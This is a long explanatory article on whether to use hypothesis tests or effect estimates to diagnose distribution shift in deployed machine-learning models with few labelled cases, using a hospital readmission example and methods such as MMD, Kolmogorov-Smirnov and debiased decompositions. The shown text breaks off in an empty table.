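# Hypothesis tests versus estimation for diagnosing distribution shift when data are limited

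## What do a test and an estimate each report when the data have changed?

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution that produced a machine-learning model's original data and the one that produces the data it receives in use. It affects models in medicine, lending, fraud detection and online services, because populations, habits and record-keeping keep changing after a model is built. Only some shifts make predictions worse. To investigate a shift, whoever runs the model can use a hypothesis test, which gives a yes-or-no answer about a stated claim, or an estimate, which gives the size of a difference and its uncertainty.

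Measuring errors directly requires labelled cases (cases with known outcomes), and these arrive slowly. Fraud may be discovered only after a chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A new site may therefore have a hundred labelled cases where the developers had thousands.

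### A model moves to a new hospital

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will soon return for an unplanned stay. Its developers checked it on 20,000 patients, and it was wrong for 15% of them. A second hospital adopts the model and, some weeks later, knows the outcomes of 100 of its own patients. The model was wrong for 22 of them.

The 20,000 patients are the source data, from the setting where the developers built or last validated the model. The 100 patients are the target data, from the setting where the model is now used. A loss function scores each prediction, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's risk is its average loss, which here is the error rate. The source risk is 15%, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, small enough to ignore. The target risk is unknown, and 22% is only an estimate from 100 patients. The performance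 drop is the target risk minus the source risk.

Two kinds of shift could lie behind such a drop. In a covariate shift, different inputs become more or less common while the link from input to outcome stays the same. In an outcome shift, the probability of the outcome changes for the same input. Suppose the model errs on 10% of patients under 65 and on 25% of older ones, and a third of the source patients are older. Either kind of shift can then take the error rate from 15% to 22%:

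| Setting | Share aged 65 or over | Error rate, under 65 | Error rate, 65 or over | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1/3 | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Target, covariate shift only | 4/5 | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| Target, outcome shift only | 1/3 | 10% | 46% | 22% |

The outcome shift might come from a home-visit programme for older patients, which keeps out of hospital many people whom the model expects back.

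Many shifts do no such damage. If the second hospital differed only in admitting more patients at weekends, and the model erred equally often on every day of the week, there would be a covariate shift but the risk would stay at 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a geometric example. Points that were spread evenly over a square become concentrated near one corner, but the curve that divides the two classes does not move, so a model that has learned the curve still classifies well. They argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, whatever the type of shift. A shift is harmful when the drop in performance exceeds a tolerance, the largest drop that the user is willing to ignore.

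### What 22 errors in 100 can show

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the analyst rejects only if the data would be too improbable if it were true. For the second hospital, a natural choice is "the target risk is no higher than 15%". The analyst also limits the false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, usually to 5%. If the true risk is 15%, samples of 100 patients contain 15 errors on average, with 21 or more in 6.6% of samples and 22 or more in 3.9%. Rejecting the null hypothesis at 22 or more errors therefore respects the 5% limit, and the hospital has just enough errors to reject it.

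The 3.9% is also this result's p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the risk were exactly 15%. It is not the probability that the model is as good as ever, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis and so cannot give its probability. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

Power is the probability that the test rejects when a stated alternative is true. If the second hospital's true error rate were 20%, the 22-error rule would reject in about 35% of samples. If it were 25%, the rule would reject in about 79%.

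An effect estimate gives the size of the drop rather than a verdict. The best single estimate is 7 percentage points. A 90% confidence interval for the target risk runs from 15.4% to 29.9%, which puts the drop between 0.4 and 14.9 points. If the sampling were repeated many times, at least 90% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The 90% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. Both the test and the interval assume that the 100 patients are a random sample of those the hospital treats, and neither is much use if, for example, outcomes for the sickest patients arrive first.

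### One calculation, two readings

The lower end of that interval also shows whether the test rejects. Let *p*(*r*) be the probability of 22 or more errors in 100 patients when the true risk is *r*. A test of "the risk is no higher than *r*₀" rejects when *p*(*r*₀) is below 5%. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, *L*, is the risk at which *p*(*L*) equals 5%. Because *p*(*r*) increases with *r*, the test rejects exactly when *r*₀ is below *L*.

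Here *L* is 15.4%, the lower end of the 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each side. More generally, Greenland and colleagues explain that if you test each possible effect size, the ones the test does not reject form the confidence interval.

Suppose the hospital will tolerate a drop of 5 points. The null hypothesis becomes "the target risk is no higher than 20%". The bound of 15.4% is below 20%, so the test does not reject (the p-value is 0.35). From the same 22 errors, the hospital can conclude that accuracy has fallen, but not that it has fallen by more than 5 points. It could have read both results from the interval without running either test.

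Engineers routinely use this correspondence between tests and confidence bounds. *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, gives an example in which 13% of a sample of 200 items are defective and the null hypothesis is that the process produces at most 10% defectives. The lower confidence bound is 9.6%, which is below 10%, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same principle in their test for deployed models, but allow for uncertainty in both the source and target risks. Their test rejects once a lower bound on the target risk exceeds an upper bound on the source risk plus the tolerance.

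The test and the interval have to come from the same method, or they may disagree. Had the model made 21 errors instead of 22, the handbook's large-sample test would give a p-value of 0.046 and reject. The matching Wilson bound, 15.1%, agrees with that test, but the simpler Wald bound, which many software packages print by default, is 14.3% and does not. The exact binomial method, used above for 22 errors, gives a p-value of 0.066 and a bound of 14.5% for 21 errors, so neither its test nor its bound rejects. With 100 cases, the result can therefore depend on a single patient or on the choice of formula. PSIAIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide by statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, notes that not every interval method matches a test, and strongly recommends alternatives to Wald intervals.

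### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a model has "drifted" may want to know whether anything has changed, whether performance has dropped, by how much, or where and why. The answer to one of these questions is often a poor guide to the others.

Data often change without a drop in the model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed a chest X-ray classifier at a hospital system in Ontario through the arrival of COVID-19. A shift test on the images and the model's outputs flagged the first wave, with some delay, but the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with a disease above patients without it, hardly changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) deliberately created harmless changes in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by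 altering the internal representations of two X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places, but a test on the representations still flagged all six alterations. They recommend reporting separately whether a change is detectable, whether it affects anything the classifier uses, and whether it worsens a given performance measure.

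A test can also miss a known change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the shift detector found no shift. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how many blood tests it ran for heart failure (BNP) and clotting (D-dimer), and those shifts coincided with worse predictions for several groups of patients, including those with respiratory disease.

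The second hospital can reject "no drop" and still not know how large the drop is, since it could be anywhere from less than half a point to almost 15 points. The hospital might ignore a drop at the low end of that range but switch the model off for one at the high end.

An average can also hide a larger drop in accuracy for some patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a readmission model that is right for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another. A two-point drop may not matter clinically, but the drop within some subgroup could be large enough to count as harm.

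The two target rows in the table above have the same risk but different causes, so they call for different repairs. More data on older patients might help with the covariate shift, but after the outcome shift the old records of older patients are misleading. Even a close look at the inputs may not reveal the cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a failed database join may have filled active users' records with zeros, in which case their chance of leaving hasn't changed. The recorded drop can look identical in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for fixing the pipeline.

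### The dispute over small samples

Singh and colleagues observe that earlier work diagnosed such drops mainly through estimation, and they propose hypothesis tests instead. They argue that tests answer simple yes-or-no questions, which is "often more feasible in settings with limited data". Their own omnibus tests check whether a badly affected subgroup exists anywhere without having to identify all of it. Singh and colleagues expect this to lower the data requirement further. They add that a test can check assumptions that other methods leave untested, such as which variables changed.

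*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), the work they contrast with their own, also lists limited labelled target data as one of its primary use cases. Its opening example is an employment model trained on census data from West Virginia, with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The method splits the nine-point drop into parts due to different kinds of shift and can give a confidence interval for each part.

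Statisticians outside machine learning have long leaned towards estimation because of how people interpret results. Greenland and colleagues argue that an effect's size and uncertainty matter far more for sound judgement than whether it is statistically significant. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistical results, reports that readers make fewer inferential mistakes with estimates and intervals, although many still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value. These arguments concern interpretation and do not address how many cases each method needs.

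*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) and *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) estimate how large each kind of shift is, while *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the target risk has risen too far above the source risk.

For a single error rate, the test and the bound are the same calculation, so there is little to disagree about. The choice between testing and estimation matters when the question involves many numbers at once. A test checks whether any group of patients at the second hospital has lost more than the tolerance, while estimation measures how much each group has lost. With 22 errors spread across all the groups, a separate estimate for each would be very rough, but Singh and colleagues claim that the yes-or-no question may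 still be answerable.

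## What does a test for any change in the data detect?

A two-sample test checks whether the second hospital's patients differ in any way from the source patients. Its null hypothesis is that the source and target data come from the same distribution. The usual version compares only the inputs, such as age, diagnoses and blood results. Because this version needs no outcomes, the hospital could run it weeks before learning which of its first 100 patients came back.

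Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a test on inputs alone can detect a covariate shift, with or without an outcome shift, but not an outcome shift on its own. Such a test could flag the second hospital's older intake, but it would miss the home-visit programme, no matter how many patients the hospital treated, because the programme does not change the inputs.

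### Comparing one variable at a time

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set out the standard procedure in *Failing Loudly*. It reduces each case to a few numbers, compares those numbers between source and target, and computes a p-value. Reduction matters most for images, since even a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 values. Analysts may keep a few principal components, the weighted combinations of values that vary most across the source data. They may train an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct each input. Or they can use the deployed model, since a classifier with ten classes turns every image into ten probabilities. The test cannot detect a change in anything the reduction discards.

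For a single number, the usual comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value *z*, it takes the share of source cases at or below *z*, *F*ₛ(*z*), and the same share of target cases, *F*ₜ(*z*). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max over *z* of |*F*ₛ(*z*) − *F*ₜ(*z*)|

In the older intake, two-thirds of the source patients but only a fifth of the target patients are under 65, a gap of 47 percentage points. With 20,000 source and 100 target patients, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 14 points in only 5% of samples, so the test would almost certainly reject.

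A record with 50 variables needs 50 such tests. If nothing has changed and the variables are independent, the chance that at least one test rejects at the 5% level is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the analyst reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the variables depend on one another, but age would have to show a gap of about 20 points instead of 14.

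### Comparing whole cases

Testing variables separately misses changes in how they combine. If high blood pressure moved from older patients to younger ones, the distributions of age and of blood pressure could each stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, commonly *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/*γ*²). The score is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance ‖*a* − *b*‖ grows, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth *γ*. For *m* source cases *s* and *n* target cases *t*, the usual estimate is

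MMD² = [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) + [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) − [2/(*mn*)] Σᵢ,ⱼ *k*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two source cases, the second is the average between two target cases, and the last is twice the average between a source case and a target case. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel apart from sampling error. If they differ, cases are on average more similar to their own group than to the other, and the result is positive. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any difference between the distributions of its input data.

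The p-value usually comes from a permutation test. The analyst pools all the cases, relabels *m* of them at random as source and the rest as target, and recomputes the MMD. If the null hypothesis is true, the original labels were arbitrary too, so repeating this many times shows which values arise by chance. When *T* of *B* shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (*T* + 1)/(*B* + 1), the formula used in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022). For example, if 12 of 999 shuffles give such a value, the p-value is 0.013.

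Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, using half of each sample for training and the other half for evaluation. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 source and 100 target cases, 100 remain for evaluation, and the classifier must get at least 61 right for a two-sided test to reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level.

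Counting right and wrong answers wastes information, because a case scored as 51% likely to be a source case counts the same as one scored at 99%. Kübler and colleagues therefore compare the average score of the held-out source cases with that of the held-out target cases. They prove that the score that minimizes squared error, with source cases labeled 1 and target cases labeled 0, also gives the test the most power. Designing the test then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, which they solve with AutoML software that chooses and tunes models automatically.

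Holding back half the data for the test reduces its power. If the average scores differ by 0.4 standard deviations, a one-sided test on 50 held-out cases from each side has a power of about 64%, whereas testing the same score on all 100 cases from each side would have a power of 88%.

### Why power falls when there are many variables

Suppose the average of one variable moves by 0.3 standard deviations and the hospital has 100 target patients. A standard test of that average has about 85% power. If the variable is one of 100 and the analyst applies the Bonferroni correction, power falls to 32%. With 1,000 variables, it falls to 15%. The shift is the same size in each case, but the correction has to allow for the extra chance of a false alarm that each added variable brings.

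MMD needs no such correction, but it loses power too, as Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They considered two normal distributions in *d* dimensions that differ only in their means, by a vector *Δ*, with variance *σ*² in every direction. If the bandwidth is the median distance between cases, a common choice, then approximately

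MMD² ≈ ‖*Δ*‖² / (*eσ*²(*d* + 2))

Adding variables that have not changed raises *d* but does not change *Δ*. Going from 10 variables to 100 makes the true MMD² about nine times smaller, because the unchanged variables dominate the distances and all pairs of cases look about equally similar. In their simulations, power fell as the dimension rose at every bandwidth they tried. Some earlier simulations had suggested that power hardly fell, because they shifted the mean of every added variable and so the total difference grew with the dimension.

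Reddi and colleagues also show that testing can be harder than estimation, contrary to a common intuition. The error of an MMD estimate does not grow with dimension, but the test loses power, so an analyst can have a good estimate of the MMD and still be unable to distinguish it from zero. For the mean of a normal distribution, by contrast, testing whether it is zero is easier than estimating it.

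Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same weakness in a small experiment on tabular data. The experiment used census records with 14 variables and shifted only age, by up to 20 years. MMD with default settings almost never flagged the change, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each variable flagged it on up to 90% of the days with drift. If only one variable has changed, testing variables separately can be the better choice, despite the correction for multiple testing.

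### How many cases the tests needed

*Failing Loudly* also reports an experiment that later researchers adopted as a benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues altered the target images in two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, made adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier), and removed images of one class. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 target images and ran each test at a 5% false-alarm rate, repeating the whole process on five random splits of the data.

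Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's output probabilities did best overall. Kübler and colleagues later ran their own method on the same kinds of shift. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
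| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Source-or-target classifier, right or wrong | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| AutoML score on raw images | 17% | 46% | 67% | 87% |

The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. Using the output probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 cases and 82% with 100. For small shifts, the rate was 14% with 100 cases and reached 54% only with 10,000. When they removed images of one digit or object, which resembles a hospital losing one type of patient, they detected the change 7% of the time with 100 cases and 70% with 10,000. These rates depend on which shifts the team simulated, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a sample size.

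The choice of reduction also has a large effect. Kübler and colleagues detected the weakest noise 80% of the time with 10,000 raw images, but only 3% of the time when they trained their test on the classifier's output probabilities, which the noise hardly changed. Missing that noise probably matters little, since a classifier whose outputs barely change also keeps most of its accuracy. With small samples, however, the output probabilities often worked better, for instance when images of one class were missing.

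Tests on real medical images also needed large samples. In their chest X-ray study, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the target sample with extra male patients. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the extra male patients made up 40% of the sample. For no clear reason, 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35 were enough to trigger a flag, but it took 30% extra patients over 65. A small radiology service may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the warning may come too late to be useful.

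### Flags without harm

Two results in *Failing Loudly* show that a detectable change need not be harmful. The tests detected a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, whose fixed split researchers had treated as random. On inspection, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The tests also detected a shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, when Rabanser and colleagues used angles from 0° to 175° as the source and from 180° to 355° as the target, but the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old.

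To judge whether a difference was harmful, the team used the source-or-target classifier to find the images that looked most typical of the target, obtained true labels for them, and checked the model's accuracy on them. By this check, the MNIST difference was harmless. The method still needs some labels, though relatively few, and it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases rather than on the target data as a whole.

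Such flags are not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the null hypothesis that the distributions were identical was false. As samples grow, the test rejects for smaller differences. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a 14-point gap to reject with 100 target patients, but a gap of less than 2 points is enough with 10,000.

Many companies instead set a threshold on the size of the change. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts a variable into bins and adds up (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*), where *p* and *q* are the source and target shares in each bin. A value above 0.2 conventionally counts as a shift. Singh tried this rule on 30 daily batches drawn from the reference data, so nothing had changed. The rule gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. This happens because, with 50 cases and ten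 equally filled bins, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.2. The index estimates the size of the change, but without a confidence interval it is worse than a test when data are limited.

### Do drift signals track performance?

The most favourable evidence comes from Subasri and colleagues, who applied MMD to the outputs of their model for predicting deaths in Toronto hospitals. They found a shift when they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, and its AUROC for patients aged 65 or over fell by 0.05. They found no shift in the opposite direction, and the model transferred well. MMD also flagged changes in blood testing, which coincided with a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. But the team chose events that clinicians would expect to matter, so the results do not show how often a shift flagged in routine monitoring is harmful.

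Studies of data streams are less encouraging. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Hinder and others in which drift raised the loss only slightly on real-world data sets. Changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes raised it no more than changes in the inputs alone.

Their own experiment used simulated streams of 1,000 cases, each with one abrupt change near the middle, and models that learned continuously but started afresh after every alarm. Detecting a severe change reduced errors, but in one family of streams with a mild change, models did worse after a correct alarm than models with no detector. More false alarms went with more errors in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two. Because each alarm discarded what the model had learned, these results reflect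 that drastic response as well as the quality of the alarms.

*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Classification accuracy was lower where detectors missed more changes, but high accuracy was also associated with many false alarms. A user who judges a detector by the classifier's accuracy may therefore choose one that raises many false alarms.

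Even a signal based on a model's errors does not identify the kind of shift. In the benchmark from *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that tracked errors raised alarms under a pure covariate shift, although calibration had eliminated false alarms on unchanging data. Users commonly take such an alarm to mean that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed and the model needs retraining, but that conclusion was wrong in this case.

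Whether a drift signal tracks performance also depends on how performance is measured. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, when its AUROC was 0.860. Over the next six years its AUROC averaged 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A drift flag in those years would have been useful to the person assigning beds, even though it would have looked like a false alarm to someone watching the AUROC.

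### The case for testing inputs anyway

The strongest reason to test inputs is that outcomes arrive late. A review of medical monitoring, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), concludes that measuring performance gives the clearest view of a model's health but suits periodic audits better than real-time use because it requires labels. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends tracking inputs and predicted risks between periodic revalidations of the model on data from new patients. Some newer label-free tests try to flag only harmful changes, but they need further assumptions.

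Input tests can detect drift sooner than error-based detectors, even when outcomes are available. In *DriftGuard* (2026), which studied supply-chain forecasts, statistical tests detected drift after 6 days, compared with 12 for a detector based on forecast errors, but the tests gave more false positives.

Tests for any change are particularly good at exposing broken data pipelines. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* notes that preprocessing code, feature definitions and data interfaces can alter a model's output even when the model stays the same, and recommends checking incoming data and missing values as well as accuracy. Suppose a laboratory switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. Every value becomes 18 times smaller, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would flag the change after a handful of patients.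 If the laboratory waited for outcomes instead, the model would spend weeks making predictions from values in the wrong units. A test would detect the failed database join at the music service just as quickly, although it could not distinguish the failure from a real fall in listening.

Input tests can also show when a performance check is out of date. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks a model each month on 90 men and 10 women, matching its usual patients. If women came to make up 90% of patients, the check would still measure accuracy on the old mix, so it would overstate the accuracy of a model that does worse on women. Labels produced by software can also become unreliable if the shift affects that software. Kore and colleagues therefore suggest using a drift flag to decide when to pay for new labels or change how the hospital selects cases for checking.

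## How is a performance drop measured and traced to its source?

A performance drop is a difference between two averages, so its uncertainty comes from both samples. The second hospital's estimated drop is 7 points, with standard errors of 4.14 points for the target risk and 0.25 for the source risk. For independent samples, the squared standard errors add, so the drop's standard error is √(4.14² + 0.25²) = 4.15 points. A large-sample 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.2 to 13.8 points, which is close to the exact interval of 0.4 to 14.9.

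Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 target patients, so more source records would hardly narrow the interval. Four times as many target patients would halve it. If the developers had also checked the model on only 100 patients and found 15 errors, the interval would run from −2 to 16 points, and the hospital could not rule out that accuracy was unchanged.

### The case for reporting sizes

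A p-value depends on both the size of a drop and the number of patients. Suppose a third hospital finds 1,563 errors in 10,000 patients. If the source risk is exactly 15%, the third hospital's p-value is about 0.04, the same as the second's. Its estimated drop is only 0.6 percentage points, though, compared with 7 at the second.

The American Statistical Association (ASA) states in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. It also says that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It lists confidence intervals among the alternatives to p-values, noting that they rely on further assumptions but may address the size of an effect more directly.

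The debate since then has been about whether to abandon significance thresholds. Matthews (2026) recounts that a 2019 editorial by Wasserstein and two co-authors urged researchers to stop using thresholds and the term "statistically significant". The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, published in reply in 2021 by the American Statistical Association, argues that tests are valuable when researchers apply and interpret them properly. It adds that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required", and that whoever sets one should consider the consequences of a wrong decision. The association's 2016 statement had also accepted that practical work often requires yes-or-no decisions, but said that a p-value alone cannot ensure they are correct.

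According to Matthews, the most widely cited recent proposal keeps a significance threshold but lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. With 100 patients, the second hospital would then need 26 errors instead of 22 to reject "no drop". If the true error rate were 25%, power would fall from 79% to about 45%. The stricter threshold is meant for claims of new scientific discoveries. A hospital that fears a missed drop more than an unnecessary review has reason to choose a looser one.

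A hospital that reports an interval still needs a threshold, but it can set one in percentage points of accuracy, so doctors can discuss what a given loss would mean for patients.

### Splitting the drop in two

The size of a drop does not show what caused it. Suppose that 60 of the second hospital's 100 patients are 65 or over, and that the model was wrong for 18 of them and for 4 of the 40 younger patients. Both kinds of shift now appear to be present:

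| Age group | Source share | Target share | Source error rate | Target error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 10% | 10% |
| 65 or over | 1/3 | 3/5 | 25% | 30% |

To separate them, let *Z*₀(*x*) be the model's expected loss on a source case with input *x*, and *Z*₁(*x*) the same for a target case. Write *E*₀ for an average over source inputs and *E*₁ for an average over target inputs. The source risk is then *E*₀[*Z*₀] and the target risk is *E*₁[*Z*₁]. Adding and subtracting *E*₁[*Z*₀] gives the split that Singh and colleagues use:

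*E*₁[*Z*₁] − *E*₀[*Z*₀] = (*E*₁[*Z*₀] − *E*₀[*Z*₀]) + *E*₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

The term in brackets is the covariate part, which measures the effect of changing the mix of inputs while keeping the source error rate for each input. The last term is the outcome part, which measures the effect of changing the error rates while keeping the target inputs.

In the example, *E*₁[*Z*₀] is 2/5 × 10% + 3/5 × 25% = 19%. This is the risk the model would have on the hospital's present patients if their outcomes still followed the source pattern. The covariate part is 19 − 15 = 4 points and the outcome part is 22 − 19 = 3 points. Economists have used similar splits since 1973 to study how much of a wage gap reflects different qualifications and how much reflects different pay for the same qualifications.

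With 100 patients, the hospital can estimate the covariate part much more precisely than the outcome part. The covariate part depends on the patients' ages and on error rates from 20,000 source cases, not on target labels, and its 90% interval runs only from about 2.8 to 5.2 points. The outcome part depends on the 22 errors found using the target labels, and its interval runs from about −3.7 to 9.7 points. The hospital can be fairly sure that its older intake raises the error rate, but it cannot tell whether the outcome shift is real.

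The parts can also cancel. If the error rate for older patients had fallen to 18% instead of rising to 30%, the covariate part would still be 4 points, the outcome part would be about −4, and the overall risk would hardly have changed.

### Estimating a risk that nobody observed

An analyst can calculate *E*₁[*Z*₀] in one line of arithmetic when there are only two age groups. With 50 variables, few source patients match any given target patient, so the analyst has to estimate *E*₁[*Z*₀] indirectly.

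An analyst can reweight the source cases so that they resemble the target. The weight is the density ratio *w*(*x*) = *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which is how many times as common an input is in the target as in the source. In the example, younger patients get a weight of (2/5)/(2/3) = 0.6 and older ones (3/5)/(1/3) = 1.8. The weighted average loss of the source patients is then 19%, as before. With many variables, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish target cases from source cases, using equal numbers of each, and take its odds that a case is from the target as the weight. If it gives a patient a 75% chance of coming from the target, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

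Weighting works only if the inputs overlap. If the second hospital treats children and the source hospital never did, *p*₀ is zero for them, and the source data contain no information about the model's error rate on children. Thin overlap is also a problem. If people over 90 make up 1% of source patients and 30% of target patients, each source patient over 90 gets a weight of 30. A thousand source patients then provide about as much information as 105 equally weighted ones.

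Cai and colleagues recommend checking whether the classifier can tell source data from target data accurately and with high confidence, since that suggests the two groups overlap too little. They also warn against including a variable such as a dataset identifier, which would separate the groups perfectly and make comparison impossible.

The other approach is to fit a model of *Z*₀ to the source errors and average its predictions over the target inputs. This plug-in estimate tends to be biased because machine-learning methods pull predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting. Suppose the fitted error rates are 12% for younger patients and 21% for older ones, when the true rates are 10% and 25%. The fitted rates still average 15% over the source patients, so checking that average would not detect the bias. Over the target patients they average 17.4% instead of 19%, which makes the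 covariate part 2.4 points instead of 4 and the outcome part 4.6 instead of 3.

More data does not fix this. The standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly, so the interval can narrow around the wrong value as the sample grows.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, use a standard correction from causal inference. It adds the weighted average of the fitted model's mistakes on source cases:

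*E*₁[*Z*₀] ≈ average over target of *Ẑ*₀(*x*) + average over source of *ŵ*(*x*) × (loss − *Ẑ*₀(*x*))

The hats mark fitted quantities. In the example, the fitted rate is 2 points too high for younger patients and 4 points too low for older ones. The correction is 2/3 × 0.6 × (−2) + 1/3 × 1.8 × 4 = 1.6 points, which brings 17.4% back to 19%.

The weights are also estimates, but an error in them affects the result less than one might expect. With weights of 0.7 and 1.6 instead of 0.6 and 1.8, the correction would be 1.2 points and the result 18.6%, which is 0.4 points off. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two fitted models, so it is small if both are fairly good and zero if either is exactly right. Statisticians call such estimates debiased. The analyst fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate on the rest to keep overfitting from affecting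 the result.

In simulations by Feng and colleagues, debiased 90% intervals came closer to containing the true value 90% of the time as the sample grew, while plug-in intervals did not. The 90% rate is guaranteed only for large samples, so with 100 labelled cases a debiased interval may still be too narrow.

### A shared population for comparison

The split above changes the inputs first and the outcomes second. Reversing the order gives a different answer, because the outcome shift affects only older patients and the source has fewer of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky avoid choosing an order by measuring the outcome shift on a third mix of inputs, made up of cases that are common in both settings. Its density is proportional to *p*₀(*x*)*p*₁(*x*)/(*p*₀(*x*) + *p*₁(*x*)), which is high only where both densities are high. In the example, this shared population is 54% under 65 and 46% older,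 and the three methods divide the 7 points as follows:

| Order of changes | Covariate part | Outcome part |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs first, then outcomes | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Outcomes first, then inputs | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Source inputs to shared inputs, then outcomes, then shared inputs to target inputs | 1.9 + 2.8 = 4.7 | 2.3 |

All three figures are valid. The outcome shift lowers performance by 3.0 for the patients the hospital now treats, would lower it by 1.7 for the source population, and lowers it by 2.3 for patients typical of both. An analyst who reports "the outcome part" should therefore state which population it refers to.

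The shared population is practical because it leaves out inputs that occur in only one setting. The weights are also bounded, so a few unusual cases cannot dominate. Cai and colleagues interpret their first covariate term as the accuracy lost from seeing more of the difficult cases that the source already contained, and the second as the accuracy lost from cases that were rare or absent there. They tried the method on census data and satellite images. The table gives the accuracy lost in each term, in percentage points, with standard errors between 0.1 and 1.0.

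| Comparison | More difficult familiar cases | Outcome shift | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
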